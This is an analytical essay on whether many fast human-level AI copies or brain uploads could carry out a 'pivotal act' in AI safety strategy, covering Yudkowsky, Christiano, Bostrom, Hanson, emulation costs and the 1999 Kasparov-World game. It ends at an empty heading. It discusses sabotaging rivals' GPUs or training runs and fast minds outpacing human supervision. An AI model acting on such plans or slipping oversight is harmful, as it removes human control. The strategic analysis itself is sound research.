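# Could many fast human-level AI copies carry out a pivotal act without superhuman intelligence?

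## Pivotal acts, and how copies, speed and quality differ

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects with advanced AI. Most people who use the term mean something a group would do with the help of a very capable AI system when several companies or governments are close to building systems they cannot control. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined it in 2015 on the website Arbital.

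People who discuss pivotal acts usually assume that the AI involved thinks better than any human. But software also has an advantage over people in numbers, since a computer can run many copies of one program, and possibly in speed, since it may be able to run each copy faster than a brain works. If the quality of AI thinking stopped rising near the level of the best human experts, could a very large number of fast copies still carry out a pivotal act?

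### What counts

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference on the same scale. Yudkowsky calls the term "pivotal act" "guarded", meaning that he expects people to stretch it and wants them not to. When a researcher learns that a favourite project matters less than they thought, they can nearly always reply that it is still relevant because it contributes to something large (mathematics, the world economy, friendliness between nations) that has some bearing on AI. Even if every link in that chain holds, the project is one input among thousands, and removing it would hardly change the outcome. If such arguments were enough, almost any research would qualify as pivotal, and funders would end up paying for papers that academics would have written anyway.

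Curing cancer would do tremendous good, but it would not be a pivotal act, because another laboratory could still build an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky also counts proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as non-pivotal.

His example of an act that qualifies is a limited AI scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the resulting simulations (emulations, or uploads) ten thousand times faster than living brains. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have decades or centuries of unhurried working time instead of a race. Because no other uploads would exist, their work would not be a marginal addition to a large existing effort. He illustrates roughly how large an effect he means with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences (AIs far beyond any human mind), with red aces good and black aces fatal.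 An action that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to people applying the term to anything that postpones advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replies that postponement can qualify if it comes with a second plan that uses the extra time to secure a lasting good outcome, so a six-year delay is enough if the second plan needs six years. That seems the right reading, and it sets a demanding standard for proposals to sabotage chips or rival projects, because sabotage only causes delay.

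The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger through several contributions, none of which would have to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI would do, and use up the opportunities for rapid growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. He adds that a laboratory with enough hard power to restrict computers worldwide could also dictate terms to every state, and that governments would see this and resist. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with layers of defence and only rarely with one heroic intervention. Another replies that advanced AI destroys the world by default, so what usually happens in complex systems is a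 poor guide.

This dispute is mostly about strategy, and resolving it would leave open how much a great many human-level minds could get done. If anything, sheer numbers would help more with the items on Christiano's list than with a single dramatic act.

### The claim that no weak act would do

The main reason to doubt that many copies could be enough is a claim in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act". This would be something that people could do with an AI too weak to be dangerous, and that would still prevent any other AI project from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has named one because none exists. MIRI's later edition of the essay keeps the argument but changes the phrase to "pivotal weak use".

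Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so about two years after the leading project can build a system able to destroy the world, five others can too. If the leader merely holds back, the others will go ahead, so the leader has to do something that stops them. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power is needed. People can't do anything like it now because their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would have to rely on a system that does things they "could not figure out how to do", and such a system is not safe merely by being weak.

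"Could not figure out" may mean that people lack an idea no human would ever have, or that they know roughly how to proceed but lack the fifty thousand expert-years the work takes. Yudkowsky allows for the second case, saying in the same essay that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given a hundred years and unlimited retries. More copies and more speed can fit a hundred years of thinking into a shorter period, but they don't provide unlimited retries. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of retries, because the first serious failure with a powerful system could be the last.

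A million fast copies of a human-level mind might carry out a pivotal act and be extremely dangerous while doing it. He would then still be right that nothing strong enough for the act is "weak" enough to be safe, but wrong to suppose that the strength has to come from better-than-human thinking.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the usual terms for three ways a mind could surpass ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence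 is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom estimates that a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human's could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A mind running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To illustrate the effect of numbers, he imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as able as Newton, that planet has 700,000 such people alive at once. Superhuman quality is harder to picture because nobody has met an example. Bostrom points to the gap between people and chimpanzees, which he doesn't think differences in speed or numbers can fully explain.

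*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter where Bostrom sets all this out, compares numbers with speed using the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would, because they mostly repeat one another's work. A group also needs a task that can be divided, has to spend time communicating, and can't produce any single thinker as quick as the fast mind. So a fast mind should match any comparable group. A possible exception is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but according to the notes, one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. Copies of a single AI model have less of this variety than a human group, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

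700,000 copies of Newton would also probably produce much less than 700,000 times as much physics as one Newton. One commenter in the reading group had counted scientific and technological advances from four published lists, and estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, which would mean that total significant output hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organization, because scientists cannot read, or even notice, most of what other scientists find. Others thought that earlier generations had simply made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a single-layer form of carbon, said that the first experiments were simple and later ones in the same area were extremely hard. The same person doubted that a scientific workforce the size of the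 one in the 1700s would keep up today's pace. The data never appeared in the thread, so the estimate deserves little weight. But if either explanation is right, a million times as many researchers would make far less than a million times as much progress.

Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, the problems it can solve as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after first building something better. Any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. Humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence. Direct reaches are harder to rank. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, numbers suit work that splits into pieces, and quality might solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could.

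### The ceiling premise

The ceiling premise is that the quality of AI thinking levels off near that of the best humans, while speed and the number of copies can still grow. It helps separate the effects of quality, speed and number, which normally increase together. If an AI that is smarter, faster and more numerous than any human team does something remarkable, it's hard to tell which of the three advantages was responsible.

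Present systems are above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions at changing people's minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. "Human-level" is therefore an average over uneven abilities, and a real plateau at that level would be just as uneven.

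Few people close to the subject expect AI ability to stop at human level. Yudkowsky argues that human ability will not bound AI at all, and cites AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Christiano, who disagrees with him about a great deal, also expects AI to become wildly superhuman, probably with no strong technological hurdle right around human level. But he thinks it is very unclear whether AI systems will understand things that people don't, or will have weaker understanding and make up for it with advantages such as much higher serial speed. The second possibility comes close to the premise of a human-level ceiling, at least for a time.

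Developers could also impose a ceiling deliberately. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limiting an AI's memory, computing power and clock speed, and building in some human biases, so that it never much exceeds a person. Their hardware limits mainly affect speed, and they warn that an AI running at human speed could still be superhuman in quality. The ceiling premise instead assumes a mind of human quality that could run at any speed.

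Because the premise holds the copies' quality at human level, only what they can do themselves counts. If quality could rise, they might design a smarter successor, and the question would become whether a superintelligence can carry out a pivotal act.

### Four bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input that limits a task. A project such as a pivotal act has four potential bottlenecks. Insight is an idea that somebody must have before the work can continue. Labor is thinking that competent people know how to do but that takes many hours. Physical time is the wait while cells grow, metal cools or a trial runs. Physical resources include chips, electricity, laboratories and raw materials.

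In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. Brain power here includes both insight and labor. Combining them is harmless when comparing people with apes, but they need to be separated for AI copies. Adding copies adds labor almost by definition, while it is disputed how much insight comes from adding more minds of the same quality.

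For labor and time there is some simple arithmetic. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job which gains nothing from extra processors limits the speed-up of the whole. If a fraction p of the work divides perfectly among N workers and the rest doesn't divide, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p at 70%, the speed-up never reaches 3.4, however large N becomes.

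Amdahl's law treats everything that doesn't divide as one lump. For AI copies it helps to split the lump in two, because a faster mind shortens a chain of reasoning and does nothing for a cell culture. The following extension is only an illustration. Let w be the share of a project that consists of physical waiting, s the share of serial thought (steps that someone has to take one after another), and p the share of parallel thought (steps that workers can divide), so that the three add up to one. Let k be the speed of each copy relative to a human, and N the number of copies. Then, as a fraction of the original duration,

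time = w + s/k + p/(kN)

Running AIs faster shortens both serial and parallel thought, while adding copies shortens only parallel thought. One example is a project that would take one human-speed worker ten years, with 10% of that time spent waiting, 20% on serial thought and 70% on parallel thought. The last column of the table uses a second ten-year project, with 50% waiting, 10% serial thought and 40% parallel thought.

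| Copies | Speed | Years, with 10% waiting | Years, with 50% waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1× | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1× | 3.007 | 6.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 1× | 3.000 | 6.000 |
| 1 | 50× | 1.18 | 5.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50× | 1.04 | 5.02 |

A million copies at human speed finish the first project in about three years, only two and a half days sooner than a thousand copies would. One copy at fifty times human speed finishes much sooner than the million slower ones, because speed also shortens the serial part. A million copies at that speed take about 1.04 years, of which one year is waiting. When waiting makes up half the project, neither more copies nor more speed can get it below five years.

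The real figures would be worse in some ways, because the formula leaves out the overhead of coordinating a million workers and the mistakes that identical copies would repeat. It also treats N and k as free choices, when both draw on the same limited computing power. Estimates of how many copies the world's chips could run vary widely.

Money and equipment can sometimes reduce the share of time spent waiting, however, since ten laboratories can run ten experiments at once. Careful thought beforehand can also make some experiments unnecessary. Yudkowsky expects much smarter minds to avoid many experiments this way, because they would learn from less evidence than people need. Under the ceiling premise, the copies would be limited to the savings that excellent human planners could find with plenty of time.

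The formula has no term for insight and assumes that a human-level mind can do every step, so it always gives a finite answer. If one step needs an idea that no such mind can have, the project never finishes, whatever the values of k and N. Extra copies might still help with ideas that are rare but within reach. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. A large population of copies could likewise pursue every known approach at once, including those a human team would have dropped as too unlikely to work.

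For that to work, somebody has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. Christiano holds that checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. Bostrom suspects that some problems have parts so interdependent that nobody can check one step separately from the rest, and thinks that any number of ordinary minds might fail to solve them. A chess match that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of weaker opponents, who voted on their moves, is some evidence on this question. For most open problems it is hard to know in advance whether more people could solve them, because a question that has been open for fifty years may need a kind of thinking that people can't do or may have had few people working on it.

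## Fifty uploaded researchers thinking at 10,000 times human speed

In Yudkowsky's upload example, human-level minds do the decisive thinking. The AI in the full version on Arbital is a "behaviorist genie", a system that carries out orders but is barred by its designers from modelling human minds in any detail. It can still design and deploy molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that work on matter molecule by molecule. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, which the AI must develop without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times human speed.

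Yudkowsky calls the upload pivotal, even though the researchers might fail, because it would drastically change the best strategy. He thinks the extra time alone could plausibly determine whether a later superintelligence achieves almost all of the possible value or almost none.

This example assumes that alignment researchers mainly lack time, and that humans can have the ideas they need. Yudkowsky seems to believe both, given his remark about a hundred years of ordinary science with unlimited retries. If he is wrong, fifty people with ten thousand years each could still be stuck. The example also involves superhuman ability, because the AI that builds the scanner does engineering that no human team has come close to. Under the ceiling premise, human-level copies would have to build the scanner themselves.

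### What 10,000 to 1 does to the calendar

Each researcher experiences about 27 years per calendar day. The "decades or centuries" of research that Yudkowsky has in mind would take no more than roughly two weeks, since three hundred years pass in eleven days. The group does 500,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Half a million ordinary researchers would match that total, but each would have only one year to follow a line of thought, compared with 10,000 for each upload.

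Everything outside the simulation slows down by the same factor.

| What the researchers wait for | Calendar time | Time as they live it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short calculation | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| A quick test | 1 minute | 7 days |
| A small experiment | 1 hour | 14 months |
| A reply from someone outside | 1 day | 27 years |
| Training a large model | 3 months | 2,500 years |

Ordinary computers would seem very slow to them. A 3-gigahertz processor would appear to run at 300 kilohertz, less than half the clock speed of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971.

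The researchers could do quite a lot of alignment work with little or no extra computing. They could define what it means for a system to accept correction, prove theorems about it, look for flaws in each other's proposals, read papers and code they had brought along, and plan experiments. Yudkowsky's own tradition leans towards this kind of theory, which may be why the example appeals to him. Other work would have to wait for computers to train and run models. The researchers would need to train a model to see how a training method affects it, and run a large model many times to study its internal workings. To find out whether a method that works on a small system also works on a bigger one, they would need to build the bigger one.

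Suppose a ten-year project consists of 99% thinking and 1% waiting for experiments. The waiting still takes 36 days, during which the researchers experience a thousand years. They would have good reason to replace experiments with reasoning where they could, and to spend years designing a batch of tests that all run in the same hour. Running tests in parallel takes more chips, though, so with enough tests the limit becomes physical resources instead of time. However long they prepared, they still could not test a method on a real superintelligence and survive if it failed.

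### Thousands of copies, and a whole economy of them

In another version of the plan, the uploads would monitor AI progress around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. A commenter proposed this in reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Critch argued that several institutions and states should bring about a large change together, because a single laboratory that plans to do it alone frightens its rivals into hurrying. The commenter suggested using AI to build fast, accurate emulations and then running "thousands of very-fast-thinking copies of your best thinkers". The commenter preferred this to melting every GPU because it destroys less property, and hoped that aligning an AI for such acts might also be easier.

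Fast uploads would have an advantage in monitoring rival projects, since a competitor's three-month training run would give them 2,500 subjective years to study the evidence. But they couldn't get the evidence by thinking. Somebody would have to gain access to the rival's data center and stop the run, and both steps could go only as fast as inspectors, courts, hackers or soldiers can act. Critch's worry also applies, because a laboratory that announces it will intervene in other people's projects is alarming whether or not it destroys anything.

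*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest account of copied human minds at work. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and works out the consequences with standard economics. Employers copy the most productive people they can find, so most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand people. A typical worker runs at about a thousand times human speed. For a job of a few hours, a worker makes a copy of itself, called a spur, that does the job and then ends or retires. Competition pushes wages down to roughly what the computing costs, the economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

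Yudkowsky's example depends heavily on there being no other uploads. In the economy Hanson describes, every firm, including those that build dangerous AI, can buy fast copies of excellent people, so fifty more researchers would give nobody a lasting lead. Hanson also expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so one mind at 10,000 times human speed would cost about as much as ten thousand minds at human speed.

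### Where brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation of that person would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

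Nobody has emulated a whole animal to a demanding version of this standard. Neuroscientists have mapped all the connections in the brains of a worm and a fruit fly, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording neural activity has been harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once. They also say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

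Max Schons, who led that project, describes the best results so far in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). A 2024 model of the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons reproduced feeding and grooming responses reasonably well, though the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere. Shiu and others have since given a fly brain model a body, as he describes in *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations*. At the human scale, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The group inferred its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Reaching 10,000 times human speed would require running it more than a million times faster, even without making the neurons more realistic.

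Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The older roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave about a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Schons expects the first human model to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Fifty copies of it would not serve Yudkowsky's purpose, which requires particular researchers with their training intact.

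Newer projects aim for a less exact copy of the brain. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement limits the accuracy of such a twin more than computing power does. They expect future models to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and whole-brain scans. Such models may be useful in medicine, but the statistics would average over the synapses that presumably store a researcher's knowledge of mathematics.

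### Could human-level copies build the scanner?

In Yudkowsky's version, an AI carries out the pivotal act with nanotechnology, and a sceptic can object that this hides the plan's need for superhuman intelligence. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a pivotal act would take without nanotechnology. It describes its estimates as rough, and many were made with the help of the AI model Claude, so the orders of magnitude matter more than the exact figures.

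The method starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically and cut into about 1.2 million blocks. They swell each block in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, then stain and photograph it. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and between one and two billion dollars in microscope parts. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds per year. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that rate correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

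No human team could supply that much labor, but the job is ideal for copies. A million of them working around the clock at fifty times human speed would finish in about eight months. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held for human tissue, the copies would need three days.

More thinking would do little to speed up the remaining steps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that researchers would first need 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. Testing the whole method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and the human scan two to four more. The post concludes that about six months is very optimistic and more than a year is likely. These figures already assume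 a superintelligence that removes every delay except the physical ones, so limiting the AIs to human-level intelligence could only lengthen them.

Modeling how neurons change over hours and days is the part most likely to need a new idea. Most existing models keep the strength of each connection fixed, so they can't learn and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The post treats this mainly as a matter of collecting data, which would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 to $10 billion for a hundred million. If that is right, competent people could do it, and the objection that the scanner needs superhuman neuroscience fails. Time is still a serious problem, because Yudkowsky estimates that the leading project has about two years before several others catch up, and building the scanner could take more than half of that.

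The scan also covers only one person, and scanning all fifty researchers in the same year would take 800,000 microscopes. A project could instead scan one researcher and make fifty copies, but the copies would all make the same mistakes.

### Would the uploads be fast?

The speed in the example is harder to defend than the scanning. A detailed emulation updates every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and in the post's model all the chips have to finish and exchange results before the next update. At N times human speed, each round can take at most 100/N microseconds. The post estimates that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per round, which fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed but not the 10 available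 at ten times.

At 10,000 times human speed, each round would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel three metres. The chips may be able to communicate somewhat less often, because signals between distant neurons take a millisecond or more to arrive. But even a millisecond of brain time shrinks to 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels thirty metres, and 20,000 present-day chips with their cooling fill a large hall.

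At five times human speed, the fifty uploads would do as much work in a year as 250 living researchers, instead of 500,000. They would need a million H100s, which would cost about $2 million an hour, or $17.5 billion a year. The thousands of copies in the other proposal would also be out of reach, since by the post's estimate all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations. Even if cost rose in proportion to speed, as Hanson supposes, running fifty uploads at 10,000 times human speed would take twenty times the world's supply of AI chips at that date.

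A simpler model of the brain might do the same thinking with much less computing power. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the brain's abilities, and his central estimate is about a thousand times lower than the post's figure for a detailed emulation. Engineers might also train a small neural network to imitate an emulation. According to the post, this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but probably wouldn't preserve how their beliefs develop over months or years, as a researcher with centuries to think would need. Yudkowsky's version avoids the problem of computing power only because an AI with nanotechnology could presumably build very different computers.

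### Why not just build better AI?

A group that understands brains well enough to run them could probably use the same knowledge to build an AI, and so could anyone who steals or copies its work. Yudkowsky himself includes among his examples of existential catastrophes a very detailed scan of a human brain that reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum and quickly leads to a brain-like AI with the wrong goals. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also attributes the harm to the research, though it grants that an emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense".

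The usual reply, that people would want uploads for their motives even if AI were more capable, depends on AI development pausing elsewhere. The LessWrong post argues that emulations will almost certainly come after AI of roughly human ability, so everyone would have to refrain from improving AI while one group scanned brains. It argues that this is unlikely without a global moratorium. The ceiling premise helps a little, because rivals couldn't overtake the uploads in quality, but they could still have far more researchers for the same money.

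### Ten thousand years with the same colleagues

In 2010 and 2011 the Mars-500 experiment shut six volunteers in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days. The uploads would experience 520 days in 75 minutes. Nobody knows how a human mind would behave after a few centuries, or whether a brain that normally lasts less than a century could keep storing new memories. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that an uploaded person could also modify their own mind, and would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

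Errors in the emulation could do damage sooner. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all change how people learn, and slightly wrong rules for how neurons change might affect an upload the way long-term drug use affects a person. The LessWrong post suggests that this could leave the upload "effectively drunk or insane". The operators could run the upload for a subjective decade overnight to look for such changes, but they couldn't compare it with the original brain, because the scan destroys it.

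The uploads would have each other for company, and as a precaution the operators could run them more slowly, save copies, and return to an earlier copy when one of them deteriorates. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with subjective age, and in his scenario employers retire old workers and replace them with younger copies. A fresh copy would have to learn its predecessor's findings from notes, but science already passes from one generation to the next this way, so the plan would lose only some of its serial advantage.

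Outside supervision is harder to arrange. A subjective decade takes just under nine hours, so an hour's pause after each one would slow the work by only about a tenth. But in that hour the supervisors would have to take in 500 researcher-years of work. They could interview a few of the researchers to check that they seemed sane and still wanted the same things, but they couldn't follow the research.

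### If the fast minds are AI models

Using human-level AI models instead of uploads removes the need to slice up a brain or wait for neurons to grow. The post estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could serve between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needs a hundred chips. In his list of possible pivotal acts, Yudkowsky describes the purpose of uploading as running humans "at speeds more comparable to those of an AI", which assumes that AI is already fast.

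If AI models replaced the uploads, the operators would know less about what the researchers want. They can choose a person to upload based on that person's whole life, and the person presumably wants humanity to survive. An AI model's motives come from training, and its good behaviour under test is weaker evidence. The LessWrong post disputes that this favours uploads, arguing that developers can see much more inside a language model than inside a person and will have tested it far more. It also doubts that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange conditions.

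The point about visibility seems only partly right, because an upload is also a program, and its operators could copy it, inspect it and put it through the same situation a thousand times. The doubt about strange conditions is stronger, and it applies to anyone who spends centuries running on a computer.

Yudkowsky's example also requires much less trust in the AI than relying on AI researchers would. The AI builds one device, which people can test on mice before they use it on anyone, and humans then do all the thinking about what a superintelligence should value. If AI models do that thinking instead, people have to judge hundreds of thousands of researcher-years of work every year. Any copy that checks the research also shares whatever flaws the model's motives have.

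## Kasparov versus the World: many weaker players against a stronger one

If computing limits hold fast minds to a few times human speed, a project has to rely mostly on having many of them. Yudkowsky thinks numbers are the least valuable thing such a project could buy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on what happens when AI systems put their abilities into improving themselves, he imagines spending a fixed amount of computing power on more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. He ranks the returns like this:

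quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He offers the ranking as an informal judgment and admits to "considerable handwaving" about brain size. Under the ceiling premise the copies can't improve in quality, so the question here is how far quantity and speed can make up for that.

### Why numbers come last

Yudkowsky argues that speed is better than quantity, citing a saying among programmers that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Some work has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people working for a year don't produce what ten people produce in ten years. A fast processor can also do the jobs of several slow ones in turn, but several slow processors can't always do the job of a fast one. This shows that speed is never worse than the same total amount of slower work, but not how much better it is.

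He gives the example of Intel, which could have doubled its research staff at great expense but didn't. He infers that the company expected most of its future discoveries to depend on earlier ones it hadn't made yet. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made outside the company.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about brain size. A processor cut into ten parts that can exchange only a little data never does better than the original and often does much worse, so he doubts that ten times as many researchers with brains one-fifth the size would be an improvement. On brain quality, he says that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in output comes from how the brains work.

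Yudkowsky was arguing with Robin Hanson, who modeled an economy of copied minds that grows mainly by adding workers. Yudkowsky complained that the model ignored everything except quantity. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible, and that every model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but said the omission still made Hanson's estimates of change predictably too low.

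Hanson disputes the chimpanzee example itself in his blog post *Debating Yudkowsky*. He thinks humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate insights through culture. Language let them pass on ideas precisely, and free hands and wide travels gave them more use for what they learned. A species that falls just short of what culture requires gains almost nothing from it. If he is right, it would be fairer to compare a million chimpanzees with a human who grew up with nobody to learn from than with a modern human, who has inherited the work of billions of people.

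Hanson also cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, which would favour a large workforce of ordinary ability. He is less convincing on why chimpanzees can't do useful work in human society. He says that people have domesticated few animal species and that most animals refuse orders, which may explain why chimpanzees don't wash dishes but not why they don't learn algebra. Yudkowsky thinks that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain and had a million years.

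The gap between chimpanzees and people is so large that each man can explain it in his own way. A 1999 chess game involved a much smaller gap, which chess ratings can measure.

### The game

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anybody who wanted to take part. He played White, and the "World Team" chose Black's moves by vote. The sides moved on alternate days, and the game lasted four months. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move.

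The organizers had reason to worry that the match would be one-sided, because in 1996 another world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who had little to coordinate them. For Kasparov's match, Microsoft set up a bulletin board for discussion and appointed four young players as advisers, who would each publicly recommend a move. They were Etienne Bacrot of France (16), Florin Felecan (19) and Irina Krush (15) of the United States, and Elisabeth Pähtz of Germany (14), according to Marko and Haworth's *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999).

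Krush became the centre of the team. She was the only adviser who spent much time on the bulletin board, and she kept a public analysis tree, which recorded possible moves, likely replies, and the best arguments for and against each line. Anyone with a new idea could check whether somebody had already refuted it. The tree also gave voters a reason to trust her recommendations.

Her reputation grew at move 10, when the World played a queen move that had not appeared in any recorded game. Krush and Ken Regan write in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999) that she found it on an old pocket chess set while playing in a tournament in Philadelphia. She tested it with her trainers and told Pähtz about it, and it narrowly won the vote. The queen attacked two of Kasparov's central pawns, and he couldn't save both. After a forced series of captures, the World had a knight and two pawns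 for a rook, which is roughly an even trade. Kasparov called the move an important contribution to chess.

Later ideas came from many people. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the World's 15th move. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a version of the world championship in Las Vegas while the game was going on, found the 18th. Someone calling himself Yasha on the bulletin board suggested the 26th, and Krush asked one of her trainers to spend a night checking it before she recommended it. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played what she recommended. At move 18 the other three advisers all preferred something else, but her choice still won by 43% to 35%.

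By move 51 each side had a queen and a few pawns, and the game seemed to be heading for a draw. The World Team had prepared for a rare ending in which each side has two queens, and asked for an endgame table, a computer's complete list of the best play from every such position. Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth, in *KQQKQQ and the Kasparov-World Game* (1999), describe the two tables that they supplied. The ending didn't arise, and the World made a series of mistakes:

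| Move | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 51 | An inferior pawn move narrowly beat the king move that the team's analysts wanted. Some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. |
| 52 | The bulletin board agreed with Krush, but two other advisers recommended a weaker king move, which won by a small majority. |
| 54 | The World advanced a pawn, which turned a drawn position into a lost one. |
| 58 | An email with Kasparov's move reached Krush late, Microsoft didn't post her reply in time, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. |

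Microsoft denied that anyone could stuff the ballot box until one participant supplied 5% of the vote for a bad move. After move 58, disgusted voters chose to give away their queen as a way of resigning, but Microsoft threw out that vote because people had voted more than once. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

The late email probably didn't change the result with best play. Ken Regan, who had helped to analyse the ending, argued in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (1999) that Krush's 58th move would have drawn. Soon afterwards Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the team, ran an exhaustive computer analysis and found two wins for White that everyone had missed. Marko and Haworth date the losing mistake to move 54. After that move Kasparov could have forced mate by move 137 at the latest, though he didn't find the winning line in his own analysis just after the game.

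### Finding a good move and choosing it

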